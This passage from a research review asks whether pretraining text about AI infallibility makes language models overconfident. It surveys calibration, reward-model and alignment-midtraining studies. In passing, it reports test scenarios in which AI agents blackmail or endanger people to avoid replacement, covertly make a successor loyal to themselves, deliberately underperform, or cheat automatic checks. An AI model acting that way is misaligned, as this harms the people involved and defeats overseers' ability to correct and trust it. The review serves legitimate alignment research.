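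Opus 4.5's estimates were 64% before the attempt, 17% late in the attempt, and 61% in an ordinary review. Any fixed belief the model may have had about AI's reliability influenced its estimates less than the material and instructions it received.

### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too, so a study that tests only models can't show whether models are unusual. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with American volunteers on the same tasks, starting with predictions of American football results and Oscar winners. ChatGPT was well calibrated on football, estimating that 67.1% of its predictions would be right when 66.4% were. For the Oscars, Gemini's average estimate of 6.13 correct categories out of 9 matched its average score exactly, while people estimated 4.29 and got 3.65.

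The chatbots did worse at judging their own performance in a drawing game. Chatbots and people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. They estimated their scores before and after the game, without learning the correct answers. A later study did the same with 22 trivia questions.

| | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches, out of 20** | | | |
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
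| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| **Trivia, out of 22** | | | |
| People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, yet it expressed even more confidence in its performance after playing than before. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's article about the study, Cash compares Gemini to "that friend who swears they're great at pool but never makes a shot". Within the game, Gemini still tended to give higher confidence to the few sketches it got right (AUROC 0.74), though that figure is uncertain because there were so few correct guesses.

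Bittel's claim that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task was true of the sketches but not of the trivia, where people's estimates moved further from their actual scores and those of both Claude models moved closer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the only chatbot that underestimated itself on trivia both before and after. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, underestimated itself before answering 30 questions about an unnamed university and overestimated itself afterwards. It expected 18.94 correct answers, got 19.28 and then estimated 20.26.

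The comparison with people also suggests where confidence comes from. ChatGPT tended to be overconfident about the same sketches as people were, with a correlation of 0.91, probably more because of the drawings than because of any belief about AI. On the trivia questions, overconfidence was correlated between most pairs of chatbots but had almost no correlation with people's. Something that chatbots share with each other but not with people could explain this pattern, but it could as easily be similar gaps in their knowledge as a shared picture of AI.

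### Models released in 2026

The newest models in these studies date from around the end of 2025. Their successors are far more capable, which limits how overconfident they can be on the same tasks. An agent that succeeds on 22% of tasks can overestimate its success rate by up to 78 percentage points, but one that succeeds on 95% can overestimate it by at most 5, even if its self-knowledge is no better. A fair comparison would need tasks that are hard for the newer model.

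Developers' own reports on recent models mostly measure whether a model answers when it should admit that it doesn't know, which is slightly different from comparing its stated confidence with its performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a test with questions on 41 topics, where the model must either answer from memory or decline to answer. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and declining counts as zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

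Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, the newer model answered about 17 more questions per hundred and got roughly two thirds of the additional ones right. This raises the net score, but users who can't tell which answers are guesses may not welcome the change.

A similar change took place between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the newer model declined fewer questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. By contrast, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as hallucinating markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

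None of these figures measures calibration, because the models didn't state probabilities. The Opus 5 report mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. But the model scored almost perfectly on a test that Anthropic calls "overconfidence", in which a colleague suggests a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and the model should read the documentation before running anything similar. Apparently, a model can state facts carelessly even if it is careful before taking actions that might do damage.

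Opus 5 describes itself modestly, often noting in interviews about its circumstances that it can't reliably examine its own workings. If its answers are still too confident, then its confidence doesn't depend on an inflated self-description, as the hypothesis would suggest it does. But the modest remarks could also be a trained disclaimer that has no effect on its other answers.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two possible reasons why a model doesn't express doubt. It may fail to recognise that its answer is doubtful, or it may have some indication of this but answer confidently because its training rewarded pleasing people. Anthropic has some evidence for the second. Its researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and found cases in which Opus 5 invented facts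 while its internal activity represented them as fabricated. These cases don't show how common this is, because they came from an early version of the model and mostly from conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning. But where it happens, high stated confidence doesn't mean the model has learned to regard itself as reliable.

### Overconfidence as evidence for the hypothesis

The degree of overconfidence in these studies fits the infallibility hypothesis, but it fits the rival explanations equally well, including the possibility that models adjust their stated confidence too little for the difficulty of the question.

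Some results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which claims of AI infallibility on the web push every model towards certainty. Developers train on much the same public web text, though they filter it differently, so if this version were right, their models should be overconfident to a similar degree. On the life-expectancy questions, Claude 3 Haiku was overconfident by 27 points and Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident by 4, although both came from the same company and made equally good guesses. On trivia, Gemini overestimated its score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet underestimated its own. Differences this large must have a cause other than the shared text.

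The underconfidence on easy questions also counts against the simple version, which predicts confidence close to 100% there. A weaker influence that adds only a few points is still possible, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't show it, because that gap combines everything that raises or lowers confidence.

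## Which stages of training produce overconfidence

Comparing versions of the same model from different points in training can narrow down the causes of overconfidence. If text about infallible AI made models overconfident directly, base models should already be overconfident, because they have been through pretraining. If the cause lies in post-training, base models should be well calibrated and their finished versions should not. Models may also pick up an assured tone from human writing in general, whatever it says about AI.

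### Base models and their finished versions

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI charted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often options given that probability were correct. Afterwards the match was noticeably worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

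Kadavath and colleagues had largely repaired the same loss of calibration in their preference-trained models by changing a single number, the *temperature*. Software divides a model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so an option at 95% might drop to 75%, but the most likely option stays the same. Preference training had therefore exaggerated the models' probabilities without destroying the information in them.

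Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on newer models. They took two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and tested the base version, the post-trained version in plain text, and the post-trained version inside its chat template. The questions came from a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration errors were:

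| How the researchers obtained confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase chosen from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training worsened calibration on every measure, although it raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. The chat template added a little more error.

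When asked to state a percentage, however, the base models were already poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.39. This error is hard to interpret. The researchers asked about each of the four options separately, and only one in four is correct, so a model that always replied "64%" would have an error of 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. A base model might do this because it has learned that AI is usually right, or because it hasn't learned to answer such requests and writes a number that looks typical. The common summary that base models are well calibrated therefore applies only to their probabilities, not to the percentages they state.

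### Why predicting text produces calibration

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient special case because a single token contains the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, so 35 answers of "Paris" would count as 70%. They then checked how often the largest group was right.

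Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even when many of the 50 attempts gave other answers.

The researchers also offer an explanation based on how pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that follows. If a model puts 70% on its top answer to a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by shifting some probability to other answers. A long training run would probably make such an easy improvement. The model can only make this correction if it can predict how its answers will be distributed, which is plausible for a capital city but not for a long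 calculation. Training on example dialogues uses the same kind of penalty, so it should do little harm. The argument doesn't apply to preference training, which uses a different penalty.

In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the version trained on example dialogues were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through preference training.

Base models' calibration has limits. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used the base versions of five Qwen3 models to judge answers from their post-trained versions. The base models' probabilities predicted correctness less well than checking whether the post-trained model gave the same answer repeatedly.

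### Annotators and hedged answers

Post-training also changes how models word their answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 exam questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, using 49 prompts. Most of the prompts asked the model to express certainty or doubt, to reason step by step, or to do both. On average, 20% of the replies to these prompts expressed certainty, with phrases such as "I'm confident", and 14% hedged, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Only 53% of the replies that expressed certainty were correct.

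To find where this preference arose, the researchers compared earlier versions of the models. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and so did a version of GPT-3 trained only on examples. The versions that had been through preference training expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

They next examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, giving it questions about capital cities with 30 common ways of beginning an answer. Plain beginnings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Finally, they counted both kinds of expression in the preference data from which that reward model had learned:

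| | In preferred texts | In rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. The effect is small. Hedges were about 12% more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones, but expressions of certainty were also about 8% more common. Direct comparisons between texts support the conclusion somewhat better, since annotators chose hedged texts 8% less often than confident ones and 9% less often than plain ones.

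Annotators may also have rejected hedged texts for reasons other than tone. In the exam experiment, only 32% of hedged answers were correct, so an annotator who ignored tone and rejected only wrong answers would still reject many hedged ones. Separating the effect of tone from that of correctness requires comparing answers that differ only in how confidently they are worded.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

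Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran such a test on reward models. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a standard test set and attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently favoured an answer with a high score over the same answer with a low one, even if annotators had rejected that answer. The models were also much more likely to choose the worse answer in a pair when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one.

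A language model trained with such a reward model can raise its reward by stating higher confidence, without improving its answers. Consistent with this, on a set of common-sense questions, models trained only on examples stated confidence levels across the scale, while versions that had been through preference training mostly stated high confidence.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

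adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer earns one point more than average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 to its reward, and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse, so the model earns more reward by expressing doubt.

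In experiments on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both corrections reduced calibration error compared with ordinary preference training. On one set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model lowered Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Since the starting model and its pretraining text were the same, this is good evidence that the reward affects stated confidence. But both corrections use a high reward as a sign that an answer is correct, so they can still reward confidence in a persuasive wrong answer.

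If a program can check the answers, a developer can reward accurate confidence more directly. *CALIBER* (2026) compares several methods that penalise the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and a target, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the true chance of success is p and the model states c, the expected penalty is:

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

The expected penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, p. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%. This scoring therefore penalizes exaggeration, while a reward for correct answers alone does not.

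### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues look for the incentive in the tests developers use to judge their models. They first show that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theorem implies that a well-calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

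A finished model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests give it no reason to. If a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave some.

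They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 stated in the question. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model that is 60% confident:

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected score of a guess |
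|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at the 0.75 threshold as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, corrects this and adds an experiment. The experiment put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring rule included in each prompt. The models declined more questions as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At the two highest thresholds, all four would have scored better by declining every question.

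#### Objections to the argument

Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the original work, which he co-wrote, as "entirely theoretical". The arithmetic shows that guessing raises test scores, but not how much of any model's behaviour results from this. Developers don't usually train on the tests themselves, so the effect depends on whether they choose data and methods that raise the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that training improves what developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration.

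The argument also explains guessing better than it explains stated confidence. A student who guesses on every exam question can still admit it afterwards. Likewise, a model could answer everything and report 30% confidence when asked, since that number doesn't affect its test score. Something else, such as the bias in reward models, must account for the high confidence that models report.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that the original analysis does not show whether a model invents a reference because training rewarded answers that look well sourced or because it doesn't know a real one. Naboulsi preregistered predictions and tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in post-trained models but not in base models.

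If the reward caused the increase, the increase should have been largest in the conditions that most encouraged invention. It was not, even after Naboulsi added three more versions. Post-trained models may instead be following the instruction to give sources. Naboulsi concludes that finding out whether the reward is the cause would require changing it during training.

Right-or-wrong rewards don't always make confidence less useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on mathematics in three ways. One version learned from a stronger model's correct solutions, another from a stronger model's token-by-token guidance on the Qwen model's own attempts, and the third through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The team measured confidence from token probabilities.

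| | Before training | Correct solutions | Guidance on its attempts | Right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of confidence before solving a problem | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy of a vote among all attempts | 46.2% | 59.8% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy of a vote among the most confident tenth | 46.4% | 54.4% | 53.5% | 62.8% |

Before starting a problem, the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards tended to be more confident about problems it would fail than about ones it would solve. After it had written out its solutions, its confidence was more useful for picking the right ones than any other model's. These figures show that "post-training" covers methods with quite different effects, but they measure discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures), not whether the model was overconfident.

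### The assured tone of human text

Pretraining could also encourage overconfidence without any claims about AI, because people seldom write down what they don't know. Someone who has no idea when a bridge opened doesn't publish a page saying so, and an encyclopaedia article doesn't list the questions its author couldn't answer. On forums, the people who reply to a question are mostly those who think they know the answer. The model is therefore trained on many questions followed by answers and few followed by an admission of ignorance.

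Zhou and colleagues note that pretraining data consist largely of written text from the internet, and suggest adding podcasts and conversations, since hedging is common in speech. But their results limit how much of models' overconfidence the shortage of speech can explain. When asked to express certainty or doubt, base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, so they had evidently learned to hedge from pretraining. The assured tone may appear mainly in plain statements, which contain no expressions of certainty or doubt.

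Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence to particular training texts. They asked open models a question, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. For each case, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They did this separately for pretraining and post-training data. They estimated a text's influence as greater the more closely the effect of training the model on it would match the effect of training the model on its own reply.

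In more than half the cases for two of the three main OLMo models, the most influential text was a pretraining text about confidence. Such a text might contain the word "confidence" but be unrelated to the question. This suggests that a model can learn how people talk about confidence without learning when confidence is justified. For the third model, texts related to the question had more influence. The estimates are noisy, and for the largest model, the average influence of the ten texts gave the opposite result from the single most influential one.

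Xia and colleagues did not look for statements about AI. A third set of retrieved texts, containing claims that AI is infallible, would show whether such claims influence stated confidence more than general talk of confidence does.

### A belief that waits for a speaker

The good calibration of base models is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that infallibility claims cause overconfidence. The probability a model gives to option B in a chemistry question measures what it has learned about chemistry and exams, not whether it has learned that AI is reliable. On Nakkiran and colleagues' account, pretraining corrects exaggerated probabilities on such questions regardless of what people write about AI on the web.

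A base model also rarely writes as an AI when it answers a plain question, as Šekrst found, so a claim about AI has no obvious bearing on its answers. Post-training creates an assistant that the claim could apply to. Confidence might then rise during post-training even though the belief behind it came from pretraining, so comparing stages shows when overconfidence appears but not where it came from.

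The timing of the shift towards confidence is some evidence against this hidden belief. If the belief took effect once a model spoke as an AI, it should have done so during training on example dialogues, which produced nearly all of the AI voice in Šekrst's tests. But Zhou and colleagues, Leng and colleagues, and Nakkiran and colleagues all found the main shift after preference training. Tests without the chat template also give some evidence against the belief. Šekrst's small model largely lost the AI voice without the template, yet the larger models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested remained poorly calibrated without it. However, these studies used different models and measures, and a reward model is usually built from a language model, so it could itself have a belief about AI from pretraining.

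Another result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fits the hidden belief better. They showed post-trained models a question with an answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. GPT-5.2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. A model that had learned that AI is more reliable than people would behave this way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident. Attributing the answer to a different AI would help distinguish the two explanations, because a belief about AI in general should raise confidence in that answer too.

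A training experiment could separate the accounts more fully. A developer would pretrain two models on the same text, but add infallibility claims for only one. The developer would then post-train one copy of each model with an ordinary reward and another with a reward for accurate confidence, measuring stated confidence after every stage on tasks that the models solve equally often. If the reward alone causes overconfidence, models trained with the same reward should be equally confident regardless of their pretraining text. If the claims matter, the model trained on them should state higher confidence than its counterpart under the ordinary reward. A difference that appeared only after post-training would be evidence of a hidden belief.

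## Experiments that change what pretraining text says about AI

The most direct way to test whether text about AI changes a model is to train several models that differ only in that text. Nobody is known to have done this with infallibility claims. The closest experiments vary how the text describes AI's behavior, such as whether AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown. They suggest how large an effect text about AI can have, how much of that effect survives later training, and what a developer gives up by changing the text.

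### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. A midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens followed, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the format of the test. Each full run, including post-training, cost about $35,000. The study compared four versions:

- an unfiltered model, trained on ordinary web text with whatever it contains about AI
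- a filtered model, trained on the same text without most of the documents about AI
- a negative model, trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems misbehave
- a positive model, trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which they behave well

The filter was a blocklist with two rules. One removed every document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". The other removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed.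 The list was deliberately broad, and it flagged a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free networking course but also mentioned "genocidal conflict" between intelligent species.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents, about half positive and half negative. They took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. They made up about 1% of the training tokens for the positive and negative models.

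To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's values. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI, and they put each question in eight formats, including both orders of the options.

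Articles and podcasts supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the invented documents described the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for these so they could see whether any effect would extend to situations the added text had not covered.

### What the models chose

These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| | Article questions | Textbook questions |
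|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, including on the textbook questions. The negative documents raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched but did not raise it on the others.

The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models is the most relevant to infallibility claims because it uses real web text in its natural amount. The positive and negative models were trained on much more text about AI. It would take about seven million documents about AI infallibility, each as long as the average invented document, to fill 1% of a 500-billion-token collection.

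But the difference between 45% and 31% has more than one possible explanation. The blocklist removed neutral and technical text about AI as well as text about hostile robots, so it's unclear which kind mattered. The unfiltered model, which started from an earlier project's checkpoint, also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the unfiltered model's higher rate may therefore come from this position bias rather than from a more negative view of AI.

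### Why adding text worked better than removing it

Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen almost nothing about how an AI acts when a lot is at stake, so it had little to base its behavior on when a prompt told it that it was an AI. Its answers to a personality questionnaire support this, since they were closer to random than the unfiltered model's. This randomness made the filtered model look worse on traits such as narcissism.

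The positive documents instead gave the model examples of good behavior to predict. They often described an AI considering the harmful action and explained why it chose the other one. On the article questions, the model chose the misaligned action 4% of the time when the researchers added these documents to filtered text, and 9% of the time when they added them to unfiltered text. This gap mostly disappeared after post-training, so removing the negative text helped little once the positive documents were included.

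A commenter on Tice and colleagues' announcement suspected a simpler reason, that the documents closely resembled the test questions. Results on the textbook questions only partly rule this out, because the same model wrote those questions in the same format about similar dangers. The four versions hardly differed on a questionnaire about general traits such as openness and extraversion, which also suggests that the effect is narrow.

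The researchers also rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind and dependable AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion. These stories did much worse than the scenario documents, although they contained more tokens. The researchers point out that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, whereas the scenario documents describe an AI's conduct in nearly every sentence.

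An infallibility claim might affect a model by offering a character to imitate or by stating something about AI. The novels offered a character but few statements about AI, so their weak effect suggests that statements matter more. But the scenario documents also contained characters and resembled the test more closely than the novels did, so the comparison doesn't settle which route matters more.

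### After post-training, and with the text added late

All versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers also trained versions with the invented documents added only during midtraining, or only during an extra billion tokens at the end. These late versions were trained on about 500 million tokens of invented text, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions that received it throughout.

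The table gives misaligned choices on the article questions. In the last column, the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Positive, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
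| Positive, at the very end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Negative, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Negative, at the very end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

The positive documents still helped, but less than before. The negative documents made the finished model worse when they were added late, but better than the unfiltered model when they were added throughout, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

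If infallibility claims work similarly, when they appear in training could matter more than how many there are. Company brochures that a developer selected for midtraining might have more influence than the same brochures scattered across the web.

The researchers put the same questions to several existing models. Without a special prompt, the post-trained OLMo 3 7B made misaligned choices 15% of the time, close to the positive model's 13%. OLMo is about the same size as the positive model but learned from far more text, and nobody had added these documents to its training. On this test, at least, more extensive ordinary training achieved nearly as much as adding the documents.

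The model's average score across seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when it received the positive documents throughout training, and to 47% when it received them late in training. The largest drops were 11 points each, on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each version, so they couldn't tell how much of the decline was due to chance.

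### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, March 2026) tested the same documents in a larger trial, using a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had released the year before. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens of the positive documents, another trained on the same amount of the negative ones, and a third skipped this step. All three then learned from worked examples and from reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

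As expected, the positive model did best on the two-choice questions and the negative model did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models behaved well much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones.

The researchers then gave the models seven chat-based tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, that tended to provoke deception. Another gave the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The positive and negative models scored about the same on five of the seven. The positive model did better on the blackmail test, and the negative one did better on a set of dilemmas about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set.

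The last group of tests had the models act as agents. In some, they could secretly break rules or deliberately underperform. In others, they received programming problems they could not solve honestly, so any model that passed the automatic checks must have cheated. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

Negative documents could help as much as positive ones, which suggests that the subject of the added text mattered more than its message. OpenAI hypothesises that documents about AI misbehaviour may make such failures more prominent to the model, so that it learns acceptable conduct faster during reinforcement learning. The smaller models' results are consistent with this, since negative documents added throughout pretraining also led to better behaviour after post-training.

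An experiment on infallibility claims needs two kinds of comparison text. If training on text that says AI never errs changed a model's confidence, the cause could be the claim or just the millions of extra words about AI and accuracy. A second model should therefore train on an equal amount of text that says AI often errs, and a third on text about something else. If claims and denials had the same effect, the first model would not have learned that AI is infallible.

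### Why the results differ

The two studies found effects in the same direction on the questions they shared, so they disagree less than they first appear to. OpenAI's agent results do not contradict the earlier study by Tice and colleagues, who ran no agent tests because their models were too weak for them. Post-training also removed most of the differences in personality scores among the smaller models. In both studies, the effect was clearest on questions close to the added documents.

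Several other differences could still explain why OpenAI found smaller effects:

- *Size.* Larger models are better at out-of-context reasoning, so the documents should have affected OpenAI's model more. But a capable model can also recognise the more acceptable of two answers without help, which leaves less room for improvement.
- *Amount of text.* OpenAI raises the possibility that 340 million tokens were too few. In the smaller model, 500 million tokens at the end of training were enough for a large effect, though a larger model with more pretraining might need more.
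- *Insertion point.* OpenAI added the documents late. This is a weak explanation by itself, because late documents had the strongest effect on the smaller base models, and those added at the very end also worked well after post-training.
- *Post-training.* OpenAI's model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which the smaller models did not. Its scores improved during this stage on all the chat tests except the one about blackmail, whichever documents it had seen.

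Post-training and how much the documents differ from the tests seem the most likely reasons, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The quality of the documents might also be a reason, since the original team spent only about three days creating the dataset.

Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the original study, now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and has moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining, mostly on a model with 120 billion parameters. Its main question is how much of the early influence remains after extended reinforcement learning.

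Public chatbots in late 2026 have all been through heavy post-training, so OpenAI's setting is closer to theirs. If infallibility claims behave like these documents, their effect would be easiest to find in answers to questions such as "Does AI make mistakes?" and hardest in the confidence a model expresses while fixing a program.

### Text that changes what examples teach

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used midtraining differently, with a strong effect on agents. It trained models on invented documents about their *model spec*, a developer's description of how a model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on conversations that showed that behaviour.

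In a toy experiment, two copies of a small Llama model trained on documents that gave different explanations for a taste in cheese. One set connected it with a preference for affordable things, and the other with a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for instance. The first copy went on to favour affordable options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the conversations were identical, the earlier documents must have determined what each copy learned from those conversations.

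The team then used a test in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on both documents and conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither worked nearly as well alone. However, when one model was trained on many more conversations that included written-out reasoning, it did almost as well without the documents, so the advantage of adding documents might disappear with heavy reasoning training.

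This suggests a more specific way infallibility claims could influence an assistant. Example dialogues contain many confident, correct answers. A model could learn from them that an assistant sounds confident when it knows the answer, or that it sounds confident because AI doesn't make mistakes. The dialogues fit both lessons equally well, so pretraining text might determine which one the model learns. The model's behavior would differ only on questions it couldn't answer.

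*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) makes a similar argument about deception. At the start of post-training, a model might assume that an AI assistant is sincerely well-behaved, or that it only acts that way. Both assumptions would lead to the same behavior in training, so more training of the same kind couldn't correct the wrong one. Overconfidence is easier to correct, because a developer can include questions that the model gets wrong and reward it for expressing doubt.

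### From moral choices to stated confidence

None of these experiments measured calibration. A two-choice question about deception measures only what a model predicts an AI would do. A model could learn to choose "check the calculation again" over "send it immediately" and still claim 95% confidence in wrong calculations. Claude Opus 5 describes itself modestly but sometimes answers too confidently, which suggests that such gaps occur.

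Tice and colleagues released their models, so a first test would take little work. Researchers could give the post-trained filtered and unfiltered versions the same factual questions, ask for a confidence percentage with each answer, and compare overconfidence. If ordinary AI discourse raises confidence, the unfiltered model should be more overconfident.

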